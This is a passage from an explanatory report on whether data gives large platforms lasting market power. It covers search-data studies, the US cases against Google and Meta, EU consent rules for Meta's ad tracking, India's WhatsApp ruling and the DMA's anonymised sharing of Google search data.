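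Klein and colleagues could not give Cliqz more data, so their experiment can't show whether Cliqz would ever have caught up with Google. Cliqz announced soon afterwards that it was closing.

Allcott and colleagues followed 43,991 phrases that were new to Bing and estimated how often people clicked the top result, a common measure of relevance, as searches for each phrase accumulated. By their formula, each doubling of searches raises the click rate by roughly half a percentage point, so going from one search to 5,000 raises it by 6.1 points. *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) analyses Yahoo data, where the comparable figure is 3 to 5 points.

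Returns diminish, as sceptics say, because a search engine needs 1,000 more searches to repeat a gain that once took ten. But more data still helps throughout the range anyone has measured. Schäfer and Sapi also found that an engine learns faster from its users as a group when it has more data on each of them. Counting searches alone may therefore understate the advantage of a company that tracks people.

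Old records seem to matter less. In *Search Engines and Data Retention* (2017), Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker found no measurable loss of accuracy when search engines kept users' data for less time. That fits Doctorow's suggestion that data goes stale quickly.

### What the Google case added

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, largely through contracts that made it the default engine on phones and browsers. He found that Google received nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. Of 3.7 million different search phrases analysed, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

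Google trains one of its ranking systems, Navboost, on 13 months of clicks. Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as many, according to the later ruling on remedies, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*.

Google answered with an internal experiment in which it retrained parts of its search engine on roughly as much data as Bing has. Its expert witness, the computer scientist Edward Fox, concluded that data explained little of the difference in quality between the two search engines. The plaintiffs' experts disputed this. Such an experiment probably understates the value of data, because cutting the data does not remove what the company's engineers have already learned from it. Klein and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their test, because Cliqz had tuned its algorithm on its full records.

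Mehta found that user data improves search results and that the default contracts had denied rivals the searches they needed. But he also cited internal Google tests suggesting that the company could let its results get significantly worse without losing much revenue. If that is right, few users would switch over a moderate gap in quality, and something other than quality must keep them at Google. The company appealed in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026).

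### Why people stay with Google

Allcott and colleagues tested this on 2,354 American desktop users. The participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, and the researchers randomly assigned them to groups. Nearly all used Google at the start.

| What the researchers did with Google users | What happened |
|---|---|
| Asked them to choose a search engine | 1.2% chose Bing |
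| Offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | 58% accepted, and a third of those stayed with Bing |
| Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left them alone | 81% accepted, and 46% of those were still using Bing after two months |

Asking people to choose a search engine changed almost nothing, so the effort of switching can't be what keeps them at Google. Trying Bing made a large difference. About 19 in 100 people who received the two-week offer ended up choosing Bing without being paid to, compared with about one in 100 of those who were only asked to choose. Two-thirds of those who stayed with Bing said it was better than they had expected.

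The two-day group shows the effect of inattention. Of those who kept using Bing, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered. Allcott and colleagues estimate that about a third of users never reconsider their default.

The researchers also made Bing worse for some users by reversing the order of its results. These users noticed and rated it lower, but the share who kept using it fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That fall was not statistically significant, though the true fall could be as large as 9 points.

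Allcott and colleagues then used a model to estimate that Bing's share of American desktop searches would rise from 11% to 24% if every user paid attention, could switch without effort and knew how good both engines were. Google would still have three-quarters of the market, because most people prefer it.

Giving Bing all of Google's click data would have a far smaller effect. The share of Bing searches in which people click the top result would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%, and Google's market share would stay at 88.9%. Even if users were attentive and fully informed, the data would shift market share by less than half a percentage point.

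Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work speculative. It covers only desktop computers, but Google's lead in data is larger on phones. Microsoft supplied the search logs, three of the five authors had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had consulted for Google in litigation.

### How both findings can be true

Klein and colleagues conclude that rivals need the leader's data, while Allcott and colleagues conclude that it would hardly help them. They differ partly because they studied different rivals. Bing has about a ninth of the market, so its data would have to double roughly three times to match Google's. An engine with a thousandth of Google's searches would need ten doublings. If the formula holds for an engine that small, Google's data would raise the engine's share of top-result clicks by 4 to 6 percentage points, several times what Bing would gain. Raters in Klein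 and colleagues' study also placed Bing fairly close to Google and Cliqz well below both.

Klein and colleagues measured only quality, but the data feedback loop also depends on better results attracting more users. This second step looks weak in search. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the loop amplifies changes in market share by only about 1%.

Their estimate leaves out some ways data could still matter. Bing's poor reputation may date from years when its results really were worse, in which case Google still benefits from an old data advantage through what people believe about Bing. The model also leaves out companies' investment decisions, so it can't test Prüfer and Schottmüller's prediction that challengers will give up.

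Many Google users would choose Bing if they had tried it, which weakens Google's long-standing claim that competition is one click away. But Bing mostly lacks people willing to try it, and click data can't provide them.

### How TikTok got past Facebook's data

When TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018, Facebook had 14 years of records of who knew whom. TikTok chose videos based on each person's behaviour. Someone who watches 20-second videos for an hour gives the software 180 reactions to learn from, so a new service can learn a user's tastes within days. By early 2025, more than 170 million Americans used TikTok every month.

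The FTC's attempt to break up Meta failed because of how the agency defined the market. It argued that Meta had kept an illegal monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It counted only apps for keeping up with friends, which left Meta competing with Snapchat and a tiny network, MeWe. Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that definition in November 2025, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). By then, Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at posts from friends. They spent most of the rest watching videos picked by software, much as they would on TikTok.

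The judge also had evidence from times when people lost access to an app, including a Meta outage in 2021 and India's ban on TikTok. When people couldn't use Facebook and Instagram, they turned first to TikTok and YouTube, and the reverse was also true, according to the Reason Foundation's *Federal Trade Commission fails to convince judge that Meta monopolizes social media*. With those two apps counted in the market, Meta's share was too small for a monopoly.

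TikTok is the sceptics' best example. Meta copied its format, as Prüfer and Schottmüller would expect of a leader, but didn't drive it out. Google's own social network, Google+, had failed despite Google's data. But TikTok had an established owner. ByteDance had already built recommendation software for huge audiences in China, and it bought Musical.ly and moved its American users to TikTok. TikTok also succeeded partly because it didn't need people's friends to join. A newcomer that did would still have had to draw people away from the networks their friends already used.

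The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the ruling depended on whether Meta holds a monopoly now, regardless of its power when it bought the two companies. The ruling therefore does not settle whether Meta was a monopoly earlier. The FTC is appealing, and its spokesman said that Meta's market power was plain to see in 2020, when the agency sued, according to Bloomberg's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reported that on 6 October 2026 the agency was still asking the appeals court to revive the case. No decision appears to have followed by early December.

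### Returns to data in retail and advertising

Retailers use sales records to forecast how much of each product to stock. In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019), Patrick Bajari and colleagues, some of whom worked for Amazon, found that a longer sales history for a product made Amazon's forecasts more accurate, with diminishing returns. Records of more products in the same category made little difference. A new shop that has sold a kettle for a year may therefore forecast that kettle's sales next month about as well as a shop that also sells 500 other kettles.

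This is good news for small retailers, but it concerns only Amazon's use of data for forecasting, not how well it can spot a seller's successful product and copy it.

Advertising looks different because the platform has to predict a rare event. In Dana's auction, one in 2,000 showings of the boot ad leads to a purchase. To estimate that rate with a typical error of 10% of its value, a platform needs about 100 purchases, or 200,000 showings. A platform with a tenth of the traffic needs ten times as long to collect them, and the boots may be out of season by then.

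A rival platform with no tracking pixels on shops' websites would also start at a disadvantage like the one Wernerfelt and colleagues measured at Meta. They found that losing off-platform data raised the typical advertiser's cost per extra customer by 31%.

Lambrecht and Tucker argue that a rival can buy similar data. But Tucker also co-wrote *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019), which tested the profiles that data brokers sell. Compared with choosing people at random, the profiles raised the chance of reaching someone with a given trait by between 0% and 77%. Buyers can't easily tell which profiles are no better than random selection.

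A company that already has an audience can collect its own data quickly, as OpenAI did within a year of showing its first ad. A newcomer without ChatGPT's users could hardly have done the same.

### Whether generative AI weakens the advantage

A language model can work out what an unusual question means even if nobody has asked it before, and unusual questions are where click records gave the leading search engine its edge. In his September 2025 ruling on remedies, for example, Mehta described a Google ranking model that was trained on a hundredth as much data as its predecessors but gave better results, especially for rare searches.

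OpenAI then showed with ChatGPT that a company with no click records could attract Google users. Mehta wrote that AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than traditional search companies had been for decades.

Better technology did little for Bing, which people already thought they knew. Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into Bing in February 2023, but its share of searches worldwide rose by less than one percentage point that year. Allcott and colleagues' results would predict this, since few Google users ever saw the improvement. By contrast, ChatGPT was a new kind of product, like TikTok, and people went looking for it.

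Chatbots still need search engines to answer questions about events after their training ended, such as who won last night's match. OpenAI asked Google for access to its search results in 2024, and Google refused. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified in April 2025 that OpenAI was years away from its goal of answering 80% of queries with its own search technology. Training on public text removes part of Google's advantage, but finding recent and unusual facts still requires an index and data on which pages people find useful. Mehta ordered Google to share some of that data with rivals.

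AI assistants may also give a new advantage to companies that already hold personal data. If Dana asks when her flight leaves and whether it clashes with her sister's birthday, the answer is in her email and calendar rather than in public text. Google may already hold both. OpenAI and Anthropic let people connect their Google accounts, so their assistants can read the same messages if Dana agrees. But Google controls that connection and could restrict it, much as Facebook could have cut off Tinder.

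An assistant's memory of past chats works more like Nest's thermostat, helping a company keep its users but not win new ones. Schäfer and Sapi found that detailed records of each user at Yahoo also sped up learning about everyone else. If the same is true of assistants, memory could help win new users too. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much less useful an assistant is to someone who switches and loses the memory built up with the old one, so the size of the advantage in keeping users is still a guess.

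### When data is a barrier

Data can keep a rival out only if more of it would still improve the rival's product at the largest size the rival can reach. This was true of Cliqz, is much less true of Bing, and seems not to be true of a shop forecasting kettle sales. The rival must also lack a good substitute for the data. Language models have become a substitute for much of the click data, and users' reactions to short videos replaced data about their friendships. Nothing similar replaces purchase records or the contents of someone's inbox.

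More data keeps rivals out only if customers also care about the difference it makes. People who search the web barely react when results get a little worse, which limits what Google gains from its click data. Advertisers track the cost of each new customer, and many would move their budgets to avoid paying 31% more. The data that best protects Google and Meta may therefore be their purchase records, which most users never see being used, rather than the searches and friendships that dominated both court cases.

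Where these conditions hold, control over the supply of new data matters more than the amount a company already has. Google's default contracts brought it new searches every day and kept people from finding out what Bing was like. A rival that received a copy of Google's records would still have to get people to try its search engine.

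## Whether user consent can limit the combining of data

Most people never see a platform collecting their purchase records and other off-platform data. If they could refuse to let it combine data about them from different sources, they would protect themselves and might also weaken its market power. European regulators have been trying to give Meta's users that choice since 2019, and much of the dispute has been about what users should have to give up to refuse.

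### What Facebook said about WhatsApp

When Facebook asked the European Commission to approve its purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, it said it could not reliably match the two services' accounts automatically. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers to their Facebook accounts. The Commission found that matching had already been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In May 2017 it fined the company €110 million for giving misleading information.

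Facebook said the errors were unintentional. The approval stood because the Commission had also considered what would happen if Facebook did match the accounts. Facebook was therefore fined for making a false statement, but the fine did not stop it from combining the data.

### Germany's case against Facebook

In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Facebook's terms on data collection. Under those terms, anyone who joined had to let Facebook collect data about them on Instagram, on WhatsApp and on any website or app that contained its code, and attach all of it to their Facebook account. The Bundeskartellamt's *Proceedings against Meta/Facebook* explains that Facebook dominated the German market for social networks, and that a dominant company may not claim such wide rights unless users consent voluntarily. In the authority's view, consent is not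 voluntary if people must give it to use the network.

The authority used the GDPR as its standard of fairness, so it could judge whether the terms broke data protection law without estimating how much data a social network would collect if it had serious competitors.

A court in Düsseldorf suspended the decision that August. It doubted that users had lost anything, since they could still give the same data to anyone else. It also wanted proof that Facebook could impose the terms because of its dominance. The second objection is serious because many small websites with no market power also make people accept tracking.

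Germany's Federal Court of Justice reversed the suspension in June 2020, but it relied much less on the GDPR. In its view, Facebook had forced an unwanted extra on people by offering only a network that draws on everything it can learn about them. Some users may like that, but others want a network that uses only what they do on Facebook itself, and the court thought a competitive market would offer both. It added that the extra data made it harder for rivals to compete for advertising, so the same terms could exploit users and shut out competitors.

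### What the EU's highest court allowed

The Düsseldorf court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether a competition authority may interpret the GDPR. In July 2023 the Court of Justice said that an authority may do so if it needs to in order to establish an abuse of dominance. However, the authority must cooperate with the data protection authorities and cannot contradict a decision they have already made about the same conduct.

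The judgment also left Meta with few legal grounds for personalised ads. Meta had long argued that these ads were part of its contract with users. Ireland's data protection authority rejected that argument and fined Meta €390 million in January 2023, after which Meta claimed a legitimate interest instead. The Court of Justice held that a contract justifies only the processing that a service cannot do without. It also rejected legitimate interest as a basis for personalised ads, because users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect it to use their data this way without their consent.

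That left consent, which the Court held people can validly give to a dominant company's use of their data. The company must prove that they gave it freely, and its dominance makes this harder to prove. Users must be able to refuse any processing not needed for the service and still have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee", wording on which Meta based its next business model.

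### How the cost of refusing changes the answer

In an experiment by Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, the median user wanted $38 to give up Facebook for a month. A user who values Facebook that much and would pay $10 a month to keep her browsing private will still accept tracking if the only alternative is to leave. Her consent shows only that she values Facebook more than her privacy.

Suppose ten people each value Facebook at $38 a month. Keeping their off-platform data private is worth $1 a month to the first, $2 to the second and so on up to $10 for the tenth. Suppose also, for simplicity, that none of them cares whether ads are relevant.

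| What people must do to refuse | How many refuse |
|---|---|
| Leave Facebook | 0 |
| Pay $6.50 a month | 4 |
| Put up with interruptions they would pay $2.50 a month to avoid | 8 |
| Press an equally prominent button, with no other cost | 10 |

All ten users would rather keep their data private, yet the number who consent ranges from ten to zero. An interruption or a hidden button discourages refusal in the same way as a fee. A regulator who looks only at the fee will underestimate the pressure to agree.

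### How the German case ended

Meta and the Bundeskartellamt had been negotiating while the courts deliberated, and the authority closed the case in October 2024. The Bundeskartellamt's *Facebook proceeding concluded* (2024) lists what Meta had changed or agreed to change:

- **Separate accounts.** Users can decide in an "Accounts Centre" whether to link Facebook with Instagram, and they can keep the two apart without a significant loss of quality.
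- **Off-platform data.** A cookie setting lets users stop Meta from combining their Facebook or Instagram data with data from other companies' sites and apps.
- **Facebook Login.** People who refuse that combination can still use their Facebook account to sign in elsewhere. Previously, they had to accept the combination to use this feature.
- **Notices.** Users who had agreed to the combining of data in the past see prominent notifications with links to the new settings.
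- **Security.** Meta still combines some data for security purposes whatever the user chooses, but only for a fixed period.

Meta withdrew its appeal, making the 2019 decision final after more than five years. The Bundeskartellamt stressed that closing the case did not mean that Meta complied with the law or that all competition concerns were resolved. It left further action partly to the Commission, which by then had a stronger law.

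### A general rule for gatekeepers

Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act turned the German idea into a duty for every gatekeeper. Unless a user consents under the GDPR's standard, a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from one of its main services with data from its other services or from other companies. It also needs that consent to use data from other companies' sites and apps to target ads. If a user refuses, the gatekeeper can ask again for the same purpose only once a year. Under the law's preamble, gatekeepers must offer people who refuse a less personalised but equivalent alternative.

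The article does not stop Facebook from using what people do on Facebook to choose the ads they see there. The GDPR governs that use.

Equivalence is also hard to achieve for some services. According to Meta (2026), a person who does not want Messenger combined with Facebook has to open a new Messenger account. At first they had to start without their contacts, but Meta added a way to transfer them after talks with the Commission. People who refuse the combination in Facebook's gaming service can play only single-player games, and they cannot use Facebook Dating. Meta says Dating needs Facebook data to keep its promise that users will not come across their Facebook friends there. This is plausible, but outsiders can't easily check whether a different design would work.

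### Three versions of one choice

Meta has offered Europeans three main versions of the choice about ads.

| Introduced | First choice | Later choice |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Pay for a service without ads, or accept personalised ads | None |
| November 2024 | Pay for no ads, or use the service with ads | Personalised or less personalised ads, which users could easily miss |
| January 2026 | Pay for no ads, or use the service with ads | Personalised or less personalised ads, with an answer required |

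Under the first version, known as pay or consent, a subscription cost €9.99 a month on a computer and €12.99 on a phone, and from March 2024 Meta charged extra for each additional account. Someone who used both Facebook and Instagram on a phone would have paid €251.88 a year to avoid tracking for ads. Meta now charges €5.99 a month on a computer and €7.99 on a phone, plus €4 or €5 for a second account, so the same person would pay €155.88 a year.

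In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded that large platforms will usually not obtain valid consent if users can only choose between being tracked and paying a fee. The Commission reached a similar preliminary view under the Digital Markets Act that July. It objected that users could not freely consent and were not offered an equivalent but less personalised version of the service (Fortune, 2024).

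Meta then added a free option with less personalised ads, which, according to Lamb, uses almost 90% less data. These ads can interrupt browsing with "ad breaks". BEUC's *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026) explains why many people may not have found this option in the 2024 version. After choosing the free service, they saw a screen with the words "all set", although the choice about personalisation was still to come. BEUC infers that the vast majority never reached that choice, but has no figures.

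### The €200 million decision

In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for breaching the Digital Markets Act. According to SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*, the decision covers the period from March 2024, when the Act's duties became binding, to November 2024, when Meta introduced a version with less personalised ads. Barczentewicz, in *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?*, compares the fine with the legal maximum of €15.2 billion and notes that the Commission left open whether the second version also broke the law.

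Meta is asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Lamb argues that the Commission ignored the 2023 judgment, in which the EU's highest court accepted a fee in a case about Meta. He adds that authorities in France, Denmark and Germany have supported paid alternatives to consent and that many other companies offer them. He argues that nobody expects broadband or news to be free, so Meta should not have to provide its service free to people whose ads earn it much less. MLex's *Meta contests EU fine for breaching DMA at court* (2025) reports that Meta also accuses the Commission of wrongly assessing the ad-free option and refusing Meta access to information.

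Meta's argument is strongest on the GDPR, since the Court of Justice mentioned a fee. But the Court allowed one only "if necessary", and it was not interpreting the Digital Markets Act, which did not yet bind Meta. The Commission and the data protection board have proposed joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together. According to a passage that BEUC quotes from them, the alternative "should not differ, in terms of performance, experience and conditions of access". Charging €5.99 for only one of the two versions is hard to reconcile with that. Meta could perhaps charge everyone the same amount, but it would probably lose many users.

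Regulators and companies also disagree about who should bear the cost of less personalised ads. Lamb reports that these ads led to 70% fewer purchases and other actions on Meta's own services. He does not say whether Meta compared the two kinds of ad in a randomised test, and people who choose less personalised ads may already be less interested in advertising. The loss of revenue is still probably large, since Meta (2025) warned investors that further changes could significantly reduce its European revenue. Barczentewicz criticises the Commission for being willing to disregard such losses. The Commission's defenders can reply that if income from data people did not freely give could justify offering them a weaker choice, the companies that track people most would have the strongest justification.

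### The 2026 screens

After the fine, the Commission warned Meta in July 2025 that its model needed more work, and this warning was a step towards daily penalties, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Faces New EU Tech Antitrust Clash After €200 Million Fine* (2025). That December Meta promised to present the choice differently. The Commission welcomed the promise in *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025), described the choice as the first of its kind on Meta's social networks, and said it would collect evidence on how many people used it.

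The next version removed the "all set" screen. A user who picks "Use free of charge with ads" must first click "Agree" to the use of personal data for ads, and then choose between personalised and less personalised ads. Meta planned that, from March 2026, users would no longer be able to dismiss these screens without choosing.

BEUC considers this an improvement but still unlawful, for several reasons:

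- **Order.** The first screen shows only the paid service and the service with ads. A person who pays may never learn that there was a free way to share less data.
- **Default.** Meta carries over each user's previous setting. For most people this was probably personalised ads, so they have to click away from it to refuse.
- **Ad breaks.** Using less data does not require Meta to interrupt people. BEUC sees the interruptions as a way of making the alternative worse.
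- **Wording.** Meta describes personalised ads by their benefits and less personalised ads by their drawbacks, and it says little about how it tracks people.
- **Changing one's mind.** The choice about personalisation is harder to find later than the choice about paying.

BEUC also complains that Meta has produced no evidence that it tested the screens for neutrality. The point about ad breaks looks strongest, because interruptions clearly affect the experience. Meta could answer that it has to make less personalised ads more noticeable because each one earns less. That would explain why it wants the breaks, but it wouldn't show that a service with them is equivalent to one without.

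Check My Ads' *Joint open letter to enforce the Digital Markets Act* (2026), also signed by the privacy groups noyb and Enforce, goes further. It calls for three options on the first screen: personalised ads, non-personalised ads that use no personal data at all, and a paid subscription without ads. Less personalised ads do not count as non-personalised, because they still depend on the content people view and the ads they respond to. Showing an ad to someone who is logged in involves some personal data, if only their language or country, so the demand for ads that use none may be impossible to meet literally, and the letter leaves Meta to work out how to comply.

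BEUC and Check My Ads want the Commission to impose daily penalties, which can reach 5% of a company's average daily worldwide turnover. Based on Barczentewicz's figure for the maximum fine, that would be about €21 million a day for Meta, so ten days of penalties could exceed the €200 million fine.

The Commission does not appear to have ruled on the 2026 screens by early December, though Check My Ads reports that Meta has told shareholders it is "aligned" with the Commission on them. The General Court does not appear to have decided Meta's appeal against the fine. Its June 2026 ruling on Meta's status as a gatekeeper was in a separate case. Euronews (2026) reported that the court found the Commission had not properly made its case for including Facebook Marketplace, Meta's classified ads service.

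### How much the screen decides

Neither Meta nor the Commission appears to have published how many people chose each option in 2026. Experiments with cookie banners suggest that such figures would depend as much on how the choice was designed as on what people want.

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues showed 40 people different consent pop-ups as they browsed. Moving the refuse button from the first screen to a later one raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The result supports BEUC's complaint about the order of Meta's screens, although the experiment was small. The effect may be weaker for Meta's 2026 version, because users who see ads can't skip the second choice.

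Christine Utz and colleagues ran much larger tests for *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), with more than 80,000 visitors to a German shopping website. They estimated that if sites asked separately about each purpose and ticked nothing in advance, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would agree to cookies from other companies. Many visitors ignore banners, so the consent rate depends heavily on how a site treats people who make no choice, and the estimate does not show that 99.9% object to tracking. Many iPhone users also refused tracking by other companies' apps once Apple's prompt made refusing easy.

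People are more likely to accept tracking when refusing it costs money. In *Paying for Privacy*, Timo Müller-Tribbensee, Klaus Miller and Bernd Skiera studied news sites that ask readers to either pay or accept tracking. Most readers accepted, few paid, and traffic did not fall. The researchers estimated that a publisher could earn about 16% more by offering this choice than by using an ordinary cookie banner, because it could track more people.

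These results complicate the case against Meta. Most news readers accept tracking rather than pay, even though they can usually find the same news elsewhere. A high rate of consent at Meta therefore does not prove that people feel trapped there, which was part of the Düsseldorf court's doubt. Unlike news readers, Meta users who dislike both options have no comparable service to switch to.

Meta also has a large financial interest in the design of the consent screen. Suppose a platform has 250 million users in Europe and earns €3 more a month from each user who accepts personalised ads. A screen that raises acceptance by 10 percentage points would bring in an extra €900 million a year, over four times the fine.

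A regulator could test the neutrality of Meta's choice screens the way companies test their sign-up pages. It could require Meta to show one random group of users the current screens and another group all three options side by side. If, for example, 15% of the first group and 35% of the second chose less personalised ads, the current screens would be steering people. If the shares were about equal, BEUC's objection to the order of the options would be much weaker. The test would cost Meta little and settle more than further legal argument about wording.

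### WhatsApp in India

India's competition authority tried to stop the combining of data for advertising altogether. In January 2021 WhatsApp told users they would have to accept new terms, including more data sharing with other Meta companies, to keep using the app. In 2016, existing users had been able to opt out of some sharing. Millions of people downloaded the rival apps Signal and Telegram, but most Indians' contacts stayed on WhatsApp.

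In November 2024 the Competition Commission of India ruled that WhatsApp had imposed unfair terms and denied rivals access to the advertising market. It fined Meta 2.13 billion rupees, about $25 million, and banned WhatsApp for five years from sharing user data with other Meta companies for advertising. It required WhatsApp to explain any sharing for other purposes and let people refuse it.

A year later an appeals tribunal upheld the fine but lifted the five-year ban, reasoning that users no longer needed it once they could choose for themselves. It later clarified that the right to choose also covered sharing data for advertising. Both sides' appeals reached India's Supreme Court in early 2026.

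The tribunal's reasoning holds only if users have a real choice about whether their data is combined. During a ban, users don't have to do anything, and Meta gains nothing by designing a persuasive consent screen. But a ban also overrides the wishes of people who would happily share their data in return for more relevant ads. The European experience suggests that a regulator who relies on user choice instead should expect years of dispute over how that choice is presented.

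### Putting a price on past use

None of these remedies compensates people for data that Meta has already used. The competition lawyer Liza Lovdahl Gormsen is seeking that compensation in a British lawsuit, *Gormsen v. Meta*, on behalf of about 45 million Facebook users, who are included unless they opt out. She argues that Facebook abused its dominance by demanding off-platform data as a condition of using the network, and that users received too little in return.

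In February 2023, the Competition Appeal Tribunal refused to let the case proceed because her method for estimating losses did not fit her legal theory. It accepted a revised version a year later. The claim is for more than £2 billion, or roughly £45 per user.

Meta then tried to stop her from claiming "user damages", which English courts award when someone uses another person's property without permission. For example, a company that stores goods in an empty warehouse without asking owes a reasonable rent, even if the owner had no other use for the space. Law360's *Meta Fails To Cut Novel Damages From Facebook Data Claim* reports that the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's attempt in July 2026.

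This argument could answer the Düsseldorf court's point that users still have their data after Facebook copies it. Users would not have to show that they had lost anything, only that Facebook should have paid for permission. The ruling leaves the argument open but does not decide whether Meta broke competition law.

The tribunal would still have to work out a reasonable price. Suppose Facebook earns an extra £2 a month from a user's off-platform data, and she would have agreed to share it for 20p. Any price between those figures would leave both better off. But the 20p may be too low if someone else's data has already revealed most of hers, as with the twins Dana and Maya.

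Competitors can also sue. In November 2025 a Madrid court ordered Meta to pay €479 million to Spanish media companies. It found that Meta had gained an unfair advantage over them in advertising by using personal data without a valid legal basis. Meta said it would appeal. Such lawsuits do not depend on users noticing what they agreed to, because publishers know when they have lost advertising.

### What refusing can achieve

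Consent has changed what Meta can demand. Europeans can now use Facebook without letting the company combine all the data it collects about them, and by 2026 they could refuse the most intensive personalisation for free. Both gains came after an authority or court made it easier to refuse, not from users threatening to leave.

Even when refusing is easy, it limits only part of what Meta can learn about a user. If she refuses to link her accounts, Facebook still records which posts she reads, which groups she joins and whom she messages there. If her friends share their contacts and purchases, Meta may still be able to infer some of what she withheld.

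Requiring consent to combine data helps Meta's users more than its competitors. If two-thirds of a platform's users refused to share their purchase records, the platform would need three times as long to collect enough records to predict how often an ad leads to a sale. That delay would hurt the platform, but one that still had the records of 80 million people would remain far ahead of a newcomer with a million users, even if all the newcomer's users agreed to share theirs.

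## Whether sharing or separating a platform's data restores competition

A Facebook user who refuses to let Meta combine her data protects herself but doesn't give Meta's rivals any data. Regulators have tried to restore competition more directly through data sharing, which gives competitors a copy of the platform's data, and data separation, which stops the platform from using data it collects in one business to gain an advantage in another. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires some of each, and its most ambitious attempt at sharing concerns Google's search records.

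### Google's first offer

Article 6(11) of the DMA requires Google to give other search engines "ranking, query, click and view data" on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Rivals can then learn what people searched for, which results they saw and in what order, and which ones they clicked. Google must anonymise any personal data before sharing it. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026), sharing should lower the barriers that scale creates in search.

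Google opened a licensing programme in March 2024, the day before the duty took effect. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google released a file of about 30 billion rows every three months. The records were 4.5 months old on average, gave no location more precise than a country, and covered clicks but no other behaviour. To protect privacy, Google left out any search that fewer than 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed in exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. It also withheld the figures for any result that fewer than five signed-in users had seen in a given country on the same type of device.

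According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, this method removed 90–100% of unique queries, and the programme attracted no meaningful interest. PPC Land reports an estimate that the data left out more than 99% of distinct queries but only about 42% of all searches. For example, if 580 people search for "weather" and another 420 each type something that nobody else does, deleting the 420 rare searches removes over 99% of the distinct queries but 42% of the searches.

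Those rare searches are the ones rivals need, as the experiment with Cliqz showed.

### Keeping rare searches without exposing people

Rare searches can also expose the people who type them. In 2006 AOL published search logs with usernames replaced by numbers, and reporters identified some of the users by reading each person's searches together. A rule that keeps only popular phrases largely prevents this, but it also deletes rare searches that wouldn't identify anyone.

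The Commission's binding decision of 16 July 2026 makes Google use a different method, in three main steps:

1. **Break up each user's history.** Google removes usernames, IP addresses and exact times. It can keep related searches together only in chains of up to three, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, a legal commentary.
2. **Delete searches with rare words.** These include full names, passwords and street addresses. According to PPC Land, a search is too risky to share if fewer than 50 people have used one of its words. Google also deletes unusually long searches.
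3. **Blur the details.** Each remaining record must fit at least 1,000 users with the same location, device type and language. For 95% of users, the group will contain at least 29,000 people.

Some invented searches show what changes when Google counts the users of each word instead of the users of the whole phrase.

| Search | People who typed exactly this | People who used its rarest word | Google's first rule | Rare-word rule |
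|---|---|---|---|---|
| hiking boots | 400,000 | 2,000,000 | Kept | Kept |
| boots narrow heel wide toes | 12 | 300,000 | Deleted | Kept |
| marta velkoyan home address | 4 | 6 | Deleted | Deleted |
| divorce lawyer baker twins aurillac | 1 | 20,000 | Deleted | Kept |

The search about narrow heels is harmless, and a small engine could learn from it. The last search shows the privacy risk of the new rule. All its words are fairly common, but Aurillac is a small French town that may have only one baker with twins, so a neighbour who saw the record could guess who wants a divorce. Google could delete this search by raising the threshold above 20,000 people per word, but that would also delete searches for many villages, medicines and products.

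Raising the minimum group from 50 in the Commission's April draft to 1,000 in the final rule makes it much harder to recognise someone from their location and device. But the rule doesn't count how many people typed the same words, so the baker's search can still pass it.

The Commission relies partly on contracts to reduce the remaining risk. Recipients must keep the data in a separate computing environment, and they may not link it to other data, try to identify anyone or pass it on. They may use it only to improve their search services, which rules out building advertising profiles or training general-purpose AI models. Independent auditors will check each recipient before it gets any data, again within six months, and then at least once a year.

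Google objects that the EU order would make it hand over private searches without adequate anonymisation or users' knowledge and consent. "People use Search for their most personal questions," its competition director, Oliver Bethell, said in Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Strict anonymisation benefits Google commercially, because the deletions that protect users also keep useful data from rivals. The objection still has some force, because leaked information can't be made private again, even if an audit leads to a penalty.

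Independent specialists have criticised both Google and the Commission. PPC Land reports that Damien Desfontaines, a privacy expert whose help the Commission sought, found fault with Google's anonymisation. *Search Data, Privacy, and the Limits of Heuristics*, by Lison, Sánchez and Stalla-Bourdillon, questions the reliance on rules of thumb in the Commission's April draft. The Wolters Kluwer commentary describes the final version as a clear improvement but expresses doubt that it meets the GDPR's standard for anonymous data.

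Part of this disagreement is about whom the law protects. If someone searches for the footballer Kylian Mbappé, the Commission says Google must hide who searched but need not hide Mbappé's name. The shared records will therefore contain personal data about the people others look up, and recipients must follow the GDPR when they handle it. The Commission can tighten the anonymisation rules later if independent tests reveal weaknesses.

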